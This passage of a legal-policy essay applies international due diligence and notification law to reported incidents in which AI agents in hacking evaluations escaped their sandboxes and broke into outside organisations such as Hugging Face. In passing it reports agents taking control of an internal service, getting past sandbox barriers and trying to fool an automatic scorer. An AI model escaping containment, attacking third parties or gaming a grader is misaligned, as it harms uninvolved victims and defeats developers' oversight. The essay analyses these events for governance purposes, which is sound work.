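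The United States does best on enforcement, since few governments could make a leading developer withdraw its best models. But officials used this power without a clear public standard that other developers could follow, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The secrecy also makes it hard for other states to judge how much effort the United States is making. The Court addressed this problem in *Corfu Channel* by letting the victim state rely on inference, because Albania held most of the evidence.

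American officials would have a weak defence if they argued that Congress has never given them the power to inspect AI laboratories. The United States defeated a similar argument by Britain in one of the oldest due diligence cases. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy, although Britain was neutral and American diplomats had warned it what the ship was for. The *Alabama* captured or destroyed dozens of American merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva held that Britain had not shown due diligence, and they refused to accept gaps in British law as an excuse. Britain had to pay $15.5 million for damage by the *Alabama* and two other ships.

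The United States has better arguments than that one. It does not accept that the no-harm rule binds states in cyberspace. The two ITLOS opinions interpret the Law of the Sea Convention, which, as Down To Earth notes, the United States has not ratified. The Court's climate opinion is about customary law, which binds the United States too, but the opinion is advisory and concerns the environment.

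Timing also helps the United States. Before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, a foreign government would have struggled to show that any reasonable state would already have been inspecting hacking tests. The British government's own institute was giving agents internet access at the time. The argument for inspection has become much stronger since the disclosure, but the White House Accord of September (described in a later section) again relies on voluntary commitments.

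### Is the standard too vague?

Even with this guidance, a government could fairly complain that it doesn't know what to do, because the opinions list half a dozen factors without weighting them. After an accident, a claimant can always name another precaution the state might have taken, to which the state can reply that it did its best. Oyarzábal, who supports the Commission's project on due diligence, acknowledges that it will have to balance flexibility against legal certainty. Progress will be slow. The General Assembly's legal committee was due to begin discussing the first report on 26 October 2026, and Ridings has asked states for examples of their practice for a second report.

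Some of the vagueness is harmless. Courts routinely decide whether a driver or a surgeon took reasonable care, and Maljean-Dubois points out that international courts are used to "fuzzy or variable notions" such as equity. Besson argues that a judge who applies the standard to particular facts can reach a definite answer. The Court also said in 2025 that the answer is objective, so a state cannot simply declare its own efforts adequate. A wealthy state with four leading developers and no rules for hacking tests would fail the standard however a court weighed the factors.

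But this reply depends on judges having cases to decide. As Besson notes, due diligence has become most important in areas with plenty of litigation, such as human rights and the law of the sea. No international court has yet decided a case about an escaped AI agent, and it may be years before one can. Until then, governments will need guidance from somewhere else.

Technical standards could define much of the care a state must take. The Court said that non-binding standards, including recommended technical norms, help determine what due diligence requires. In climate cases, judges can consult the Paris Agreement and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve. The Court treated full compliance with the climate treaties as evidence, but not proof, that a state was substantially meeting its customary duties.

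Nothing in AI has the standing of the climate panel's work. The nearest equivalent is probably the International AI Safety Report, but independent experts write it and governments do not approve the text. For hacking tests, the best available starting point may be the terms Anthropic now sets for its outside evaluators, such as a sealed sandbox and live monitoring, each of which an inspector could verify in an afternoon.

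Besson distrusts this solution because she thinks long checklists encourage courts to ask whether a state followed the procedure instead of whether its conduct was reasonable. They also hand the decision to professional associations and scientific experts. This is a particular problem for AI, because many of the people who know enough to write the standards work for the companies that would have to follow them.

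OpenAI's response to the broken service in early July would have passed most checklists for handling a security breach. Its mistake was to restart the evaluations on 7 July, and recognising that required judgement. Technical standards are therefore most useful as a minimum. A state is almost certainly not being diligent if it does not enforce even the obvious ones, but even if it enforces them all, it may still have to explain why it let a particular test go ahead.

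## Assessing risk beforehand and warning those who may be hurt

A government will find it much easier to explain why it allowed a dangerous test if someone first assessed the risks and wrote down the reasons. The no-harm rule includes a series of such procedures, which are its most specific part. Lawyers can argue at length about whether a state was careful enough, but they can settle whether a dated assessment exists by checking the file.

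### The steps in order

The final text of the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) contains roughly six steps. The right-hand column gives a possible equivalent for an AI evaluation.

| Step | Articles | Equivalent for a dangerous AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1, 2 and 6 | Decide whether the test could do significant harm to outsiders |
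| Impact assessment | 7 | Study how the agents might get out and whom they might hurt |
| Prior authorisation | 6 | An official permits the test, and can withdraw permission |
| Notification | 8 | The hosting state tells the governments at risk, and shares the technical basis |
| Consultation | 9 to 11 | The governments discuss precautions |
| Emergency warning | 16 and 17 | Plan for an escape, and warn those in danger at once if one happens |

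The operator normally writes the risk assessment, but the International Law Commission expected the state to name an authority to check it, and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. OpenAI could therefore assess the risks of its own hacking tests, as long as someone in government read the assessment and could refuse to allow the tests.

A major change to an activity needs fresh authorisation. One of the Commission's examples is the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity, and running an old test on a much more capable model fits that description well. A rule like this would have required the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to reconsider whether to give newer models internet access.

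The notification rule is harder to apply to AI. The hosting state must wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. That wait is reasonable for a dam, but an AI model may be out of date by then. Governments could instead notify each other once about a whole programme of tests, with limits on what it may include, and again if the programme changes.

If consultation fails, the other state has no veto, and the hosting state may go ahead as long as it takes the other state's interests into account. A government that has received no notice can start the process by giving documented reasons for its concern, and during the talks it can ask for precautions or a temporary suspension. After 21 July 2026, any government would have had good reasons to ask the United States about hacking tests. But the Commission thought it might be unreasonable to demand much stricter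 precautions than the requesting state applies at home, which would have made it harder for Britain to demand them while AISI's own agents were on the open internet.

### Pulp Mills

The two leading cases show that the International Court of Justice takes these steps seriously, but also that states that skip them may face few consequences.

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, a country planning works that might affect the river had to inform a joint commission, which had 30 days to assess whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 April 2010* (2010), Uruguay gave a Spanish company initial permission for a pulp mill in October 2003 and gave a Finnish company permission for a second mill nearby in February 2005. Uruguay did not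 give the joint commission the information it needed, despite several requests. It sent Argentina the environmental assessments only after issuing the initial permits, and it authorised construction before the two countries had finished negotiating. Argentina sued in May 2006. The Spanish company gave up its site that September, but the Finnish mill opened in November 2007.

In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment whenever a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, "in particular, on a shared resource". The assessment must come before the project starts, and monitoring must continue afterwards, if necessary for as long as the project lasts. The Court left each state to decide what the assessment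 must contain. It also found that the documents Argentina relied on, including the 2001 articles, created no duty to consult local people, although Uruguay had consulted them.

This holding binds every state, but it concerns industry and the environment, so applying it to software requires the same contested step as applying the no-harm rule to software. The judgment is more directly useful on the duty to inform. Uruguay could not rely on what the mill companies had told the joint commission, because the treaty placed that duty on the state. By analogy, a developer's blog post would not fulfil its government's duty to notify other governments.

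The International Court of Justice's press release *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) reports that the Court found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations. By eleven votes to three, it found that Uruguay had not broken its substantive ones, because Argentina had not proved pollution damage or a lack of diligence. The only remedy was the Court's declaration of the procedural breach. The judges refused to order the mill's demolition, compensation for Argentine tourism and farming, or a guarantee that Uruguay would behave differently.

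Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the distinction between procedural and substantive duties artificial and object that it ruled out compensation. They have a point, because proper consultation might have changed where or how the companies built. But a court cannot easily value the loss caused by a missed consultation, and Argentina had not shown that the mill had done any damage. The remedy would matter more in a law that applied these steps to AI. A public declaration that it broke the law may influence a government, but probably would not be enough to deter a company racing to release a model. A statute would need to impose fines for skipping an assessment, even if nobody was hurt.

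### A road beside a river

In December 2010 Costa Rica started building a road of nearly 160 km, some 108 km of which ran along the San Juan River in Nicaragua, in places within five metres of the bank. Soil from the works could wash into the river, and protected wetlands lay nearby. The International Court of Justice (2015) found that the road posed a risk of significant harm across the border, and that Costa Rica should therefore have assessed the impact before starting.

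Costa Rica had three defences. It said it had made a preliminary assessment and found no serious risk, but it produced no evidence of that assessment. It also claimed an emergency, because of a confrontation with Nicaragua over nearby territory, but it had declared the emergency after work began, and the road would take years to build. The Court did not decide whether a real emergency would have excused the failure to assess the risk. Finally, Costa Rica pointed to several studies it had done since 2012. These did not meet the duty to assess risk beforehand because they examined damage from the stretches already built, not the risk of future harm.

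AI developers could easily end up making the same arguments. A developer that considered the risks informally would need a record showing that it did. Pressure to release a model on time, which OpenAI's executives reportedly cited, is a much weaker excuse than a border confrontation. OpenAI's August report on the intrusion is detailed and useful, but like Costa Rica's later studies, it came after the event.

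Nicaragua could not prove significant harm, since the road contributed at most 2% of the river's sediment. The International Court of Justice's press release *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), which covers this case and a related one, reports that Nicaragua too received only a declaration. In the related case, Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged the same river without an assessment, but it lost because the dredging was too limited to create a significant risk. Screening can therefore exempt an activity from all the later steps, as it should for most AI tests.

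The judgment also has a loophole. A state must notify and consult if its assessment confirms a significant risk. Because Costa Rica had never made the assessment, the Court did not decide whether it should have notified Nicaragua. A state can thus avoid a finding that it failed to notify by never assessing the risk. Any AI law should make the duty to warn depend on the risk itself, whether or not the developer has assessed it.

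### What an assessment would contain

The 2001 articles require only an evaluation of the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states. The Commission pointed to a 1991 convention on environmental impact assessment, drawn up under the UN's economic commission for Europe, which lists nine items. They adapt quite well to a hacking test such as ExploitGym:

- the purpose of the test, including which safeguards are off and why
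- the alternatives, such as a network with no outside connection, leaving out tasks that no model has ever solved, or not running the test
- the outsiders whom agents could reach, such as code-hosting sites, cloud companies and people whose credentials are exposed online
- the harm the agents might do to them, and how serious it would be
- the precautions that would keep the harm to a minimum
- the assumptions behind all this, and the evidence for them
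- what nobody knows, such as how an unreleased model behaves when it gets stuck
- who will watch the runs, and what will make them stop the test
- a summary that a non-specialist can understand

The list of assumptions would probably have been the most valuable item in July. HSF Kramer, a law firm, explains that OpenAI's sandbox was sealed off from the internet except for one internal service, which agents needed to install software packages. The test was safe only if agents could not get through the barriers around them. That assumption would have been hard to defend in writing on 6 July, because agents had just taken administrator-level control of an internal service.

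An assessment cannot list flaws that nobody has discovered, but the assessor can assume that there is one and ask what would happen next. If hundreds of agents would have internet access and nobody would notice for days, the test is not ready to run. Uruguay argued in Pulp Mills that a state need not assess remote or purely speculative risks. An AI developer could reasonably say the same about an agent causing a war, but not about an agent getting out of a sandbox, which was no longer a remote or speculative risk.

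### Warning people who cannot yet be identified

The people at risk from a smelter live downwind, but an AI agent with internet access can reach almost anyone. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 targets. A developer therefore could not warn every possible victim before a test, and most would ignore a warning.

The International Law Commission considered a similar problem, in which a state makes every effort but still cannot identify all the states at risk before it authorises an activity. The state then has a reasonable time to identify the others, and must notify them as soon as it does. Only a state that has made this effort is excused for not notifying them earlier. OpenAI's own records from May showed agents using Hugging Face, so a developer under the same duty could not have claimed in July that the possible victims were unknown.

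Some advance notice is still possible. The articles also require states to inform the public that may be affected, which for AI could mean publishing a description of the kinds of tests a developer runs. Developers could send fuller notice to the few organisations that agents are most likely to target. Hugging Face was an obvious candidate because it hosts a large share of the datasets used to test models. For everyone else, a national contact point could pass on warnings. This could have helped Anthropic, which at first reached only two of the three organisations its models had broken into.

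The best model for the warning comes from nuclear power. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, and other countries began to find out when workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation. As Pemmaraju notes, the accident led to two conventions that year, on early notification and assistance. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state whose accident may affect other countries must promptly tell them, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

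The convention requires the warning to give the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop. The warning must also describe the radioactive release and how it will probably behave over time, the weather that will carry it, the results of monitoring, and the protective measures outside the site.

A useful warning about an escaped agent would list the credentials, internet addresses and tools it has used, so that the recipient can block them and search its own records. It would also describe the routes still open to the agent, what it seems to be after and whether it is still running. Finally, it would state what the developer has already shut down and name someone who will answer the phone.

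While it was investigating the attack, Hugging Face knew only that an AI agent was responsible. Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that a victim's decisions about insurers, clients and the police depend on whether it is dealing with a criminal, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test. Hugging Face asked leading commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It had to use GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders, but this access would have helped more during the investigation. A warning should therefore also include an offer of technical help.

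### What the reporting laws require

Legislators have written several reporting laws, but none was designed to warn the victim of an escaped agent. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier (highly capable) model | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |
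| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | The same | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred | An office within the state's financial regulator |
| EU, AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | A breach of personal data | 72 hours where feasible | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
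| EU, cybersecurity law (NIS2) | The attacked organisation, if the law covers it | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report in a month | The national cybersecurity authority |

The victim faces the strictest reporting deadline. If the European rules applied to Hugging Face, it might have had to report the break-in within one or three days, without knowing who was responsible. The developer has more time, even though only it can look up who was responsible. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds a firmer deadline for developers, with a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach due within five days.

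California's and New York's laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the attack on Hugging Face meets the definition. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

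When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to deceive it. The later finding that most were trying to fool the automatic scorer makes that part of the definition easier to meet. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. Showing a catastrophic risk is still the main obstacle, because the statutes refer to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An attack that hundreds of agents carried out without their developer noticing is some evidence of such a risk, but OpenAI could plausibly argue that a few copied repositories fall far short of a catastrophe.

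The EU's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a limited theft of data may not count. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests of a prototype that the developer never meant to release.

The break-in ended on 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If all these laws had been in force and had covered the incident, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the European code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so it would have had time to meet all three. It could have complied without Hugging Face learning anything sooner, because each deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident, and none of the three sets of rules requires the developer to tell the victim.

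OpenAI acted fairly quickly once it knew about the credentials, contacting Hugging Face the day after the alert of 19 July, whereas Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations its models had broken into. OpenAI's serious delay came before the alert. Under a duty like the one in the 2001 articles, it would have had to search its records on 5 July, when it opened a security incident, and warn Hugging Face about the tokens its agents had used in May. The attack in July relied on different credentials, so the warning might not have stopped it. But Hugging Face would have had several days to look for other exposed tokens, and it would have known whom to call when the intrusion began. A shorter deadline for notifying victims would do little to prevent such a delay. The law would need to require the developer to look for victims as soon as its agents escape, and to tell them directly.

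### Two objections to early warning

Security specialists may worry that an early warning will show attackers where the flaws are, which is a good reason not to publish an unrepaired flaw but not a reason to withhold a private warning. OpenAI reported the flaw in its internal service to the software's maker on 6 July without telling anyone else how to exploit it. It could have told Hugging Face which tokens to cancel without mentioning the flaw. Even under the exception for secrets in the 2001 articles, a state must share as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the likely harm. Secrecy gets harder as the number of recipients grows. A warning to thousands of companies will leak, so the first message should contain only what they need to protect themselves.

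Lawsuits are a more serious worry, because a company's lawyers will read every warning as a possible admission. Cameron noticed that OpenAI said in its first disclosure that it expected such attacks to become more common, which would help a future claimant argue that the next one was foreseeable. A company that is sued over what it disclosed will disclose less next time. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies give a short notice at first and a fuller report after they have dealt with the incident, and would let them combine and anonymise some reports. Combined or anonymised reports would work for a regulator, but a victim needs to know who attacked it.

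A legislature could instead stop claimants from using the warning itself as evidence of fault, while letting them prove the same facts from the developer's logs. It should not grant immunity for the incident, because a careless developer could then escape liability just by sending a warning. Even without any protection, a developer can warn a victim that agents used certain credentials at certain times without discussing fault. Staying silent is also risky for the developer, since every day the victim spends looking for the wrong attacker adds to the loss it may later claim.

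## Which state answers, and how it could be held to account

Once a victim knows whose agents broke into its systems, its government has to decide which state to complain to. The company, the servers and the people who set up the test may all be in different countries. The government also has to decide what to complain about, because a state can be responsible for its own actions or for failing to stop a private company.

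### Acts and failures to act

The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a separate text from its articles on prevention, set out which conduct counts as a state's own. Anything a government department does in its official capacity counts, even if its staff exceed their authority. A private company's conduct normally counts only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. As far as anyone knows, the United States had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack was not an act of the United States under these rules.

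A state can also break an obligation by doing nothing. McIntyre (2020), in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, gives the example of a government that fails to stop a private company from polluting a shared river. According to the Commission, governments have complained about omissions at least as often as about actions.

Both kinds of responsibility can arise in one dispute. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that the seizure was not Iran's act, but that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the militants' conduct became Iran's own. Similarly, if a government learned that a developer's AI agents were inside a foreign network, and told the developer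 to leave them there and collect what they found, the intrusion would probably become the government's own act.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, so its conduct counts as Britain's. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state that chooses to use AI in cyber operations is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, even if nobody intended them. His argument seems to fit a safety test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, though he is not writing about such tests. Britain could still deny that it had broken any obligation, because a state's conduct is not necessarily unlawful and there may be no international rule against pestering one software maintainer.

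### One test in four countries

Suppose a developer incorporated in state A tests a model in a data centre in state B. A contractor in state C set up the test and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. An agent escapes, breaks into a company's servers in state D and destroys some of its data.

The articles on prevention place the duty on the "state of origin", where the activity is planned or carried out. The International Law Commission explained that a state can qualify through territory, jurisdiction or control. Jurisdiction includes activities outside a state's territory that international law allows it to regulate, such as those on a ship flying its flag. Control means running a place without a legal right to it, as South Africa did in Namibia. A state does not control servers in another state in this sense just because one of its companies rents them.

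If several states' jurisdictions compete, that of the state where the activity takes place prevails. B would therefore answer first, although it probably knows least about the test. B is free to inspect a data centre on its own soil or shut it down. This weakens any comparison B might draw with a foreign ship passing through its coastal waters, where the duty of prevention belongs to the flag state, because a coastal state has to let the ship pass.

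However, B's jurisdiction does not relieve A of its own duties. The developer's staff presumably planned the test in A, and the Commission wrote that states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply with the articles and, where appropriate, act jointly.

| State | Connection with the test | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer's home, where its staff planned the test | Required a risk assessment, a sealed sandbox and live monitoring, and ordered the developer to stop |
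| B | The servers are on its territory | Required data centres to report dangerous tests, and disconnected the servers after a warning |
| C | The contractor built the test environment there | Required contractors to check for an open internet connection before handing over a hacking test |

D's government would do best to complain to A first, because A could order the developer to hand over its logs or stop the run, wherever the servers were. The case against B would be strong only if B had ignored a warning. The case against C would be the weakest, unless C knew that local firms were building hacking tests for foreign developers.

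A fifth state could easily be involved. In July the agents attacked Hugging Face from a hijacked application on Modal's cloud. If that application had been running in state E, the attack would at first have seemed to come from E, whose government would have known nothing about it. Under the Corfu Channel formula, E would have had no duty to act until it knew. E would also have been the state most likely to suffer if the victim's government had retaliated too quickly.

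### What D must prove about causation

D's government must then show that each state's failure caused the damage. Marques distinguishes factual causation, meaning the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, meaning the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding someone responsible.

Factual causation is difficult to prove for an omission, because D has to show what would have happened under a rule that A never made. In this example, a required check of the sandbox would very probably have exposed the open connection. Causation would be harder to prove if the agent had escaped through an unknown flaw, since no inspector would have found the flaw either. D would then have to argue that monitoring would have caught the agent in time. OpenAI's estimate that its own monitor would have raised the alarm before the breach supports this kind of argument.

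A would probably reply that the contractor's mistake, or the agent's own choices, broke the chain of causation. The argument about the contractor is weak, because catching such mistakes is one of the main reasons to inspect a test. As for the agent, Marques discusses outsiders who manipulate AI systems, and thinks that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference might break the chain. By that standard, an agent that hacks into computers during a hacking test would not break the chain, because it is doing roughly what its developer asked, but to the wrong target.

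In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, whether or not its efforts would have succeeded. The judges noted that the combined efforts of several states might achieve what one state's could not. But the Court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the genocide. If a court took the same approach here, D might win a declaration that A, B and C were all in breach, but get no money from any of them.

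### Models that anyone can download

In all these examples the developer could have switched the model off, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. In Hendrix (2026), *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, the Stanford researcher Graham Webster points out that anyone can install such a model and run it "without the permission or observation of the model provider". He also expects copies that people install themselves to have fewer safeguards than the versions developers host.

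Now suppose that the developer in A publishes its model's weights, and someone in B downloads them and runs an agent that damages the company in D. B is clearly a state of origin. A has no control over what happens in B, so its duty of care has to concern the decision to publish. A could require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, or forbid the release. Afterwards it can do little except warn other governments.

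The articles on prevention impose a continuing duty, which is hard to apply to a published model. The Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, when the state must deal with the new risk. The state can drain the reservoir, but it has no way to recall a model that has been copied a million times. If someone works out next year how to make a harmless published model good at hacking, state A will have missed its only chance to prevent it. A diligent state would therefore have to allow for later improvements in how people use a model, as well as test what it can do on the day of release.

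D's claim against A would still have two weaknesses. If the user in B is a criminal, the user's decision comes between the release and the damage, as it does in the Commission's example of stockpiled weapons. If several similar models are free to download, the user could have chosen another one, so A's decision may have made no difference. A could add that open models also prevent harm, since Hugging Face relied on one to investigate the July attack. But Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Hendrix that criminals will benefit before defenders do, because defenders have much more to protect.

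China matters most here because its companies publish the strongest open models. There had been reports that Beijing might keep the weights of China's best models from foreign users, but in July Xi Jinping spoke in favour of openness. Webster found the signals unclear and was not confident that the releases would continue forever. If China started licensing releases, it would find it harder to argue that a state has no practical control over open models.

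### Bringing a claim

Before D's government could bring a claim, the company would normally have to try the courts of the state it blames, a requirement known as exhausting local remedies. Suing A in D's own courts would probably fail, because states are generally immune from each other's courts for their official acts.

D also needs an international court, and no such court can hear a case against a state that has not consented. A state can consent through a treaty made for the dispute, as Canada did over the Trail smelter, or through a clause in an older treaty, as Uruguay had done in Pulp Mills. It can also make a general declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, though fewer than half of the UN's members have one in force. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s and the People's Republic of China has never made one, so D would probably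 need the agreement of either of these two main hosting states to sue it. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion without any state's consent, but the Court would probably not use the opinion to decide who was at fault.

Much of the evidence would be abroad. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack largely from logs recovered from the computer the agents used as a base, and it had to decipher many of their commands. Another victim might not recover such logs, and even Hugging Face could not have learned from them what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May. An international court can ask a state for documents but cannot seize them. In Corfu Channel, Britain refused to produce some naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. The Court's willingness to rely on inference would help D only if D had enough facts to draw inferences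 from.

Under the articles on prevention, if the states cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, any of them can require an impartial fact-finding commission, whose report they must consider in good faith. This might be more useful to D than a court judgment, because D's main problem is finding out what happened. But the articles are not a treaty, so A could refuse.

D could also take countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation it owes to A, such as part of a trade agreement, until A makes amends. Under the articles on state responsibility, D must normally first call on A to comply and offer to negotiate. Its countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force. If D turns out to be wrong about A's breach, its countermeasures are unlawful.

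These conditions make countermeasures a poor way to stop a fast attack. The articles allow urgent steps to protect a state's rights, but only against the state in breach. If D hacked into the data centre to shut down the agents, it would interfere with computers in B, which may have done nothing wrong. D would then risk violating B's sovereignty, as the Royal Navy violated Albania's by clearing mines from Albanian waters. D could more safely take an unfriendly but lawful step, such as banning the developer's products.

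### How often states are held responsible

McIntyre finds that courts and tribunals have seldom held a state responsible for harming a shared river, even though the damage is usually obvious and fairly easy to trace to a state. An AI intrusion may be neither obvious nor easy to trace. The victims in Anthropic's case noticed nothing for months, and Hugging Face could not tell who was attacking it. According to McIntyre, uncertainty about what the rules require has led governments to use negotiated settlements, treaty committees and special liability schemes instead, with very limited success.

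He is more hopeful about recent cases, especially a 2018 judgment in which the International Court of Justice awarded compensation for environmental damage for the first time. But Nicaragua had done that damage itself, by digging channels on Costa Rican territory, so the judgment is of little help to a state complaining about a private company. A state that wins may also wait decades for payment. Albania lost the Corfu Channel case in 1949 and did not agree to pay until 1992.

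The nuclear accident at Chernobyl is the most discouraging precedent. The Soviet state ran the reactor itself, so its responsibility did not depend on a failure to regulate someone else. Malone notes in *The Chernobyl Accident* that experts generally considered the reactor's graphite design outmoded and that other countries had largely abandoned it. According to Stichting Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, the American secretary of state, George Shultz, said that international law required states to report such incidents promptly. Yet no government brought a claim against the Soviet Union. In a 1991 written answer to Parliament, the British prime minister confirmed that Britain had received no compensation for its farmers or tourist businesses.

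The reasons were partly technical. In May 1986, lawyers quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* pointed out that the Soviet Union had not joined the relevant treaties and had never accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Governments with their own reactors may also have been reluctant to set a precedent that could be used against them. If so, a government that hopes to attract AI developers might hesitate for the same reason.

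A better example came in November 1986, when a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel polluted the Rhine as far as the Netherlands. Without a court order, Switzerland acknowledged to Germany that it had failed to exercise due diligence in regulating the industry. Switzerland shared the river with its neighbours and would have to keep dealing with them, which probably influenced it more than the threat of a lawsuit.

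Because there are so few judgments, a government deciding whether to fund AI inspectors has little reason to fear losing a case if it doesn't. The shortage does not show that states think they have no duty, since many disputes end in private.

### The same attack by a Chinese company's model

Without courts, the rule depends largely on reciprocity. States follow it because they expect to need it themselves one day. Schneier suggested that the July intrusion would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. That scenario is a good test of whether reciprocity would work between rivals.

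American officials would first have to decide whether the attack was an accident. Hugging Face took a week to learn that it was dealing with a test gone wrong, and few people in Washington would readily believe that explanation from a Chinese company. Nguyen, who worked on cyber discussions between the two countries for more than a decade, told Hendrix that trust had been low from the beginning. Each government would suspect the other of passing off deliberate attacks as accidents.

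If the Americans did believe it, they would want China to stop the tests, hand over the logs and explain why nobody had warned them. The no-harm rule would require roughly that, but the United States has said that it sees no general obligation of this kind in cyberspace, and China could quote that statement in reply. China would also be reluctant to share the logs, because the United States might learn from them how well China's models hack. The United States would have the same worry if the positions were reversed.

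Retaliation could also harm the state that retaliates. Sherman points out that if Washington had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face could not have used the one that helped it respond to the attack.

The rule still has some use between rivals. Each country has developers whose tests could go wrong, so each could be harmed by the other's carelessness, and Webster thinks both have reason to fear criminals using AI. He recommends what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would reduce the risks at home without waiting for a deal. Most of what due diligence requires would fit that approach, because a state can inspect its own laboratories without trusting the other. Warnings are different because they need a channel and a recipient who will believe them. Webster mentioned a new channel on AI between the two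 governments, but little about it is public. Nguyen doubts that the governments will agree on anything before a serious incident forces them to.

### The European Union as market regulator

The strongest official response from outside the United States has come from the European Union, which is regulating companies that sell in its market but has not accused the United States of breaking any duty. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that place models on the EU market and requires them to appoint a representative in the EU. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that developers are not beyond the EU's reach just because they are based in the United States.

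This avoids most of D's difficulties, because the European Commission does not need American consent or proof that the United States was careless. It can also demand evidence. Righini noted that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine on its own.

European Commission officials said on 31 July that they were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later. By early September it had sent its first reported requests for information, to developers it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents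 in which developers had lost control of their models.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

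Formal proceedings seem close. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that they could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It had also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU, though its powers do not depend on the answer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

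The companies' best defence is that these tests fall under the AI Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market and the prototype was unreleased. He considers this a structural gap, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

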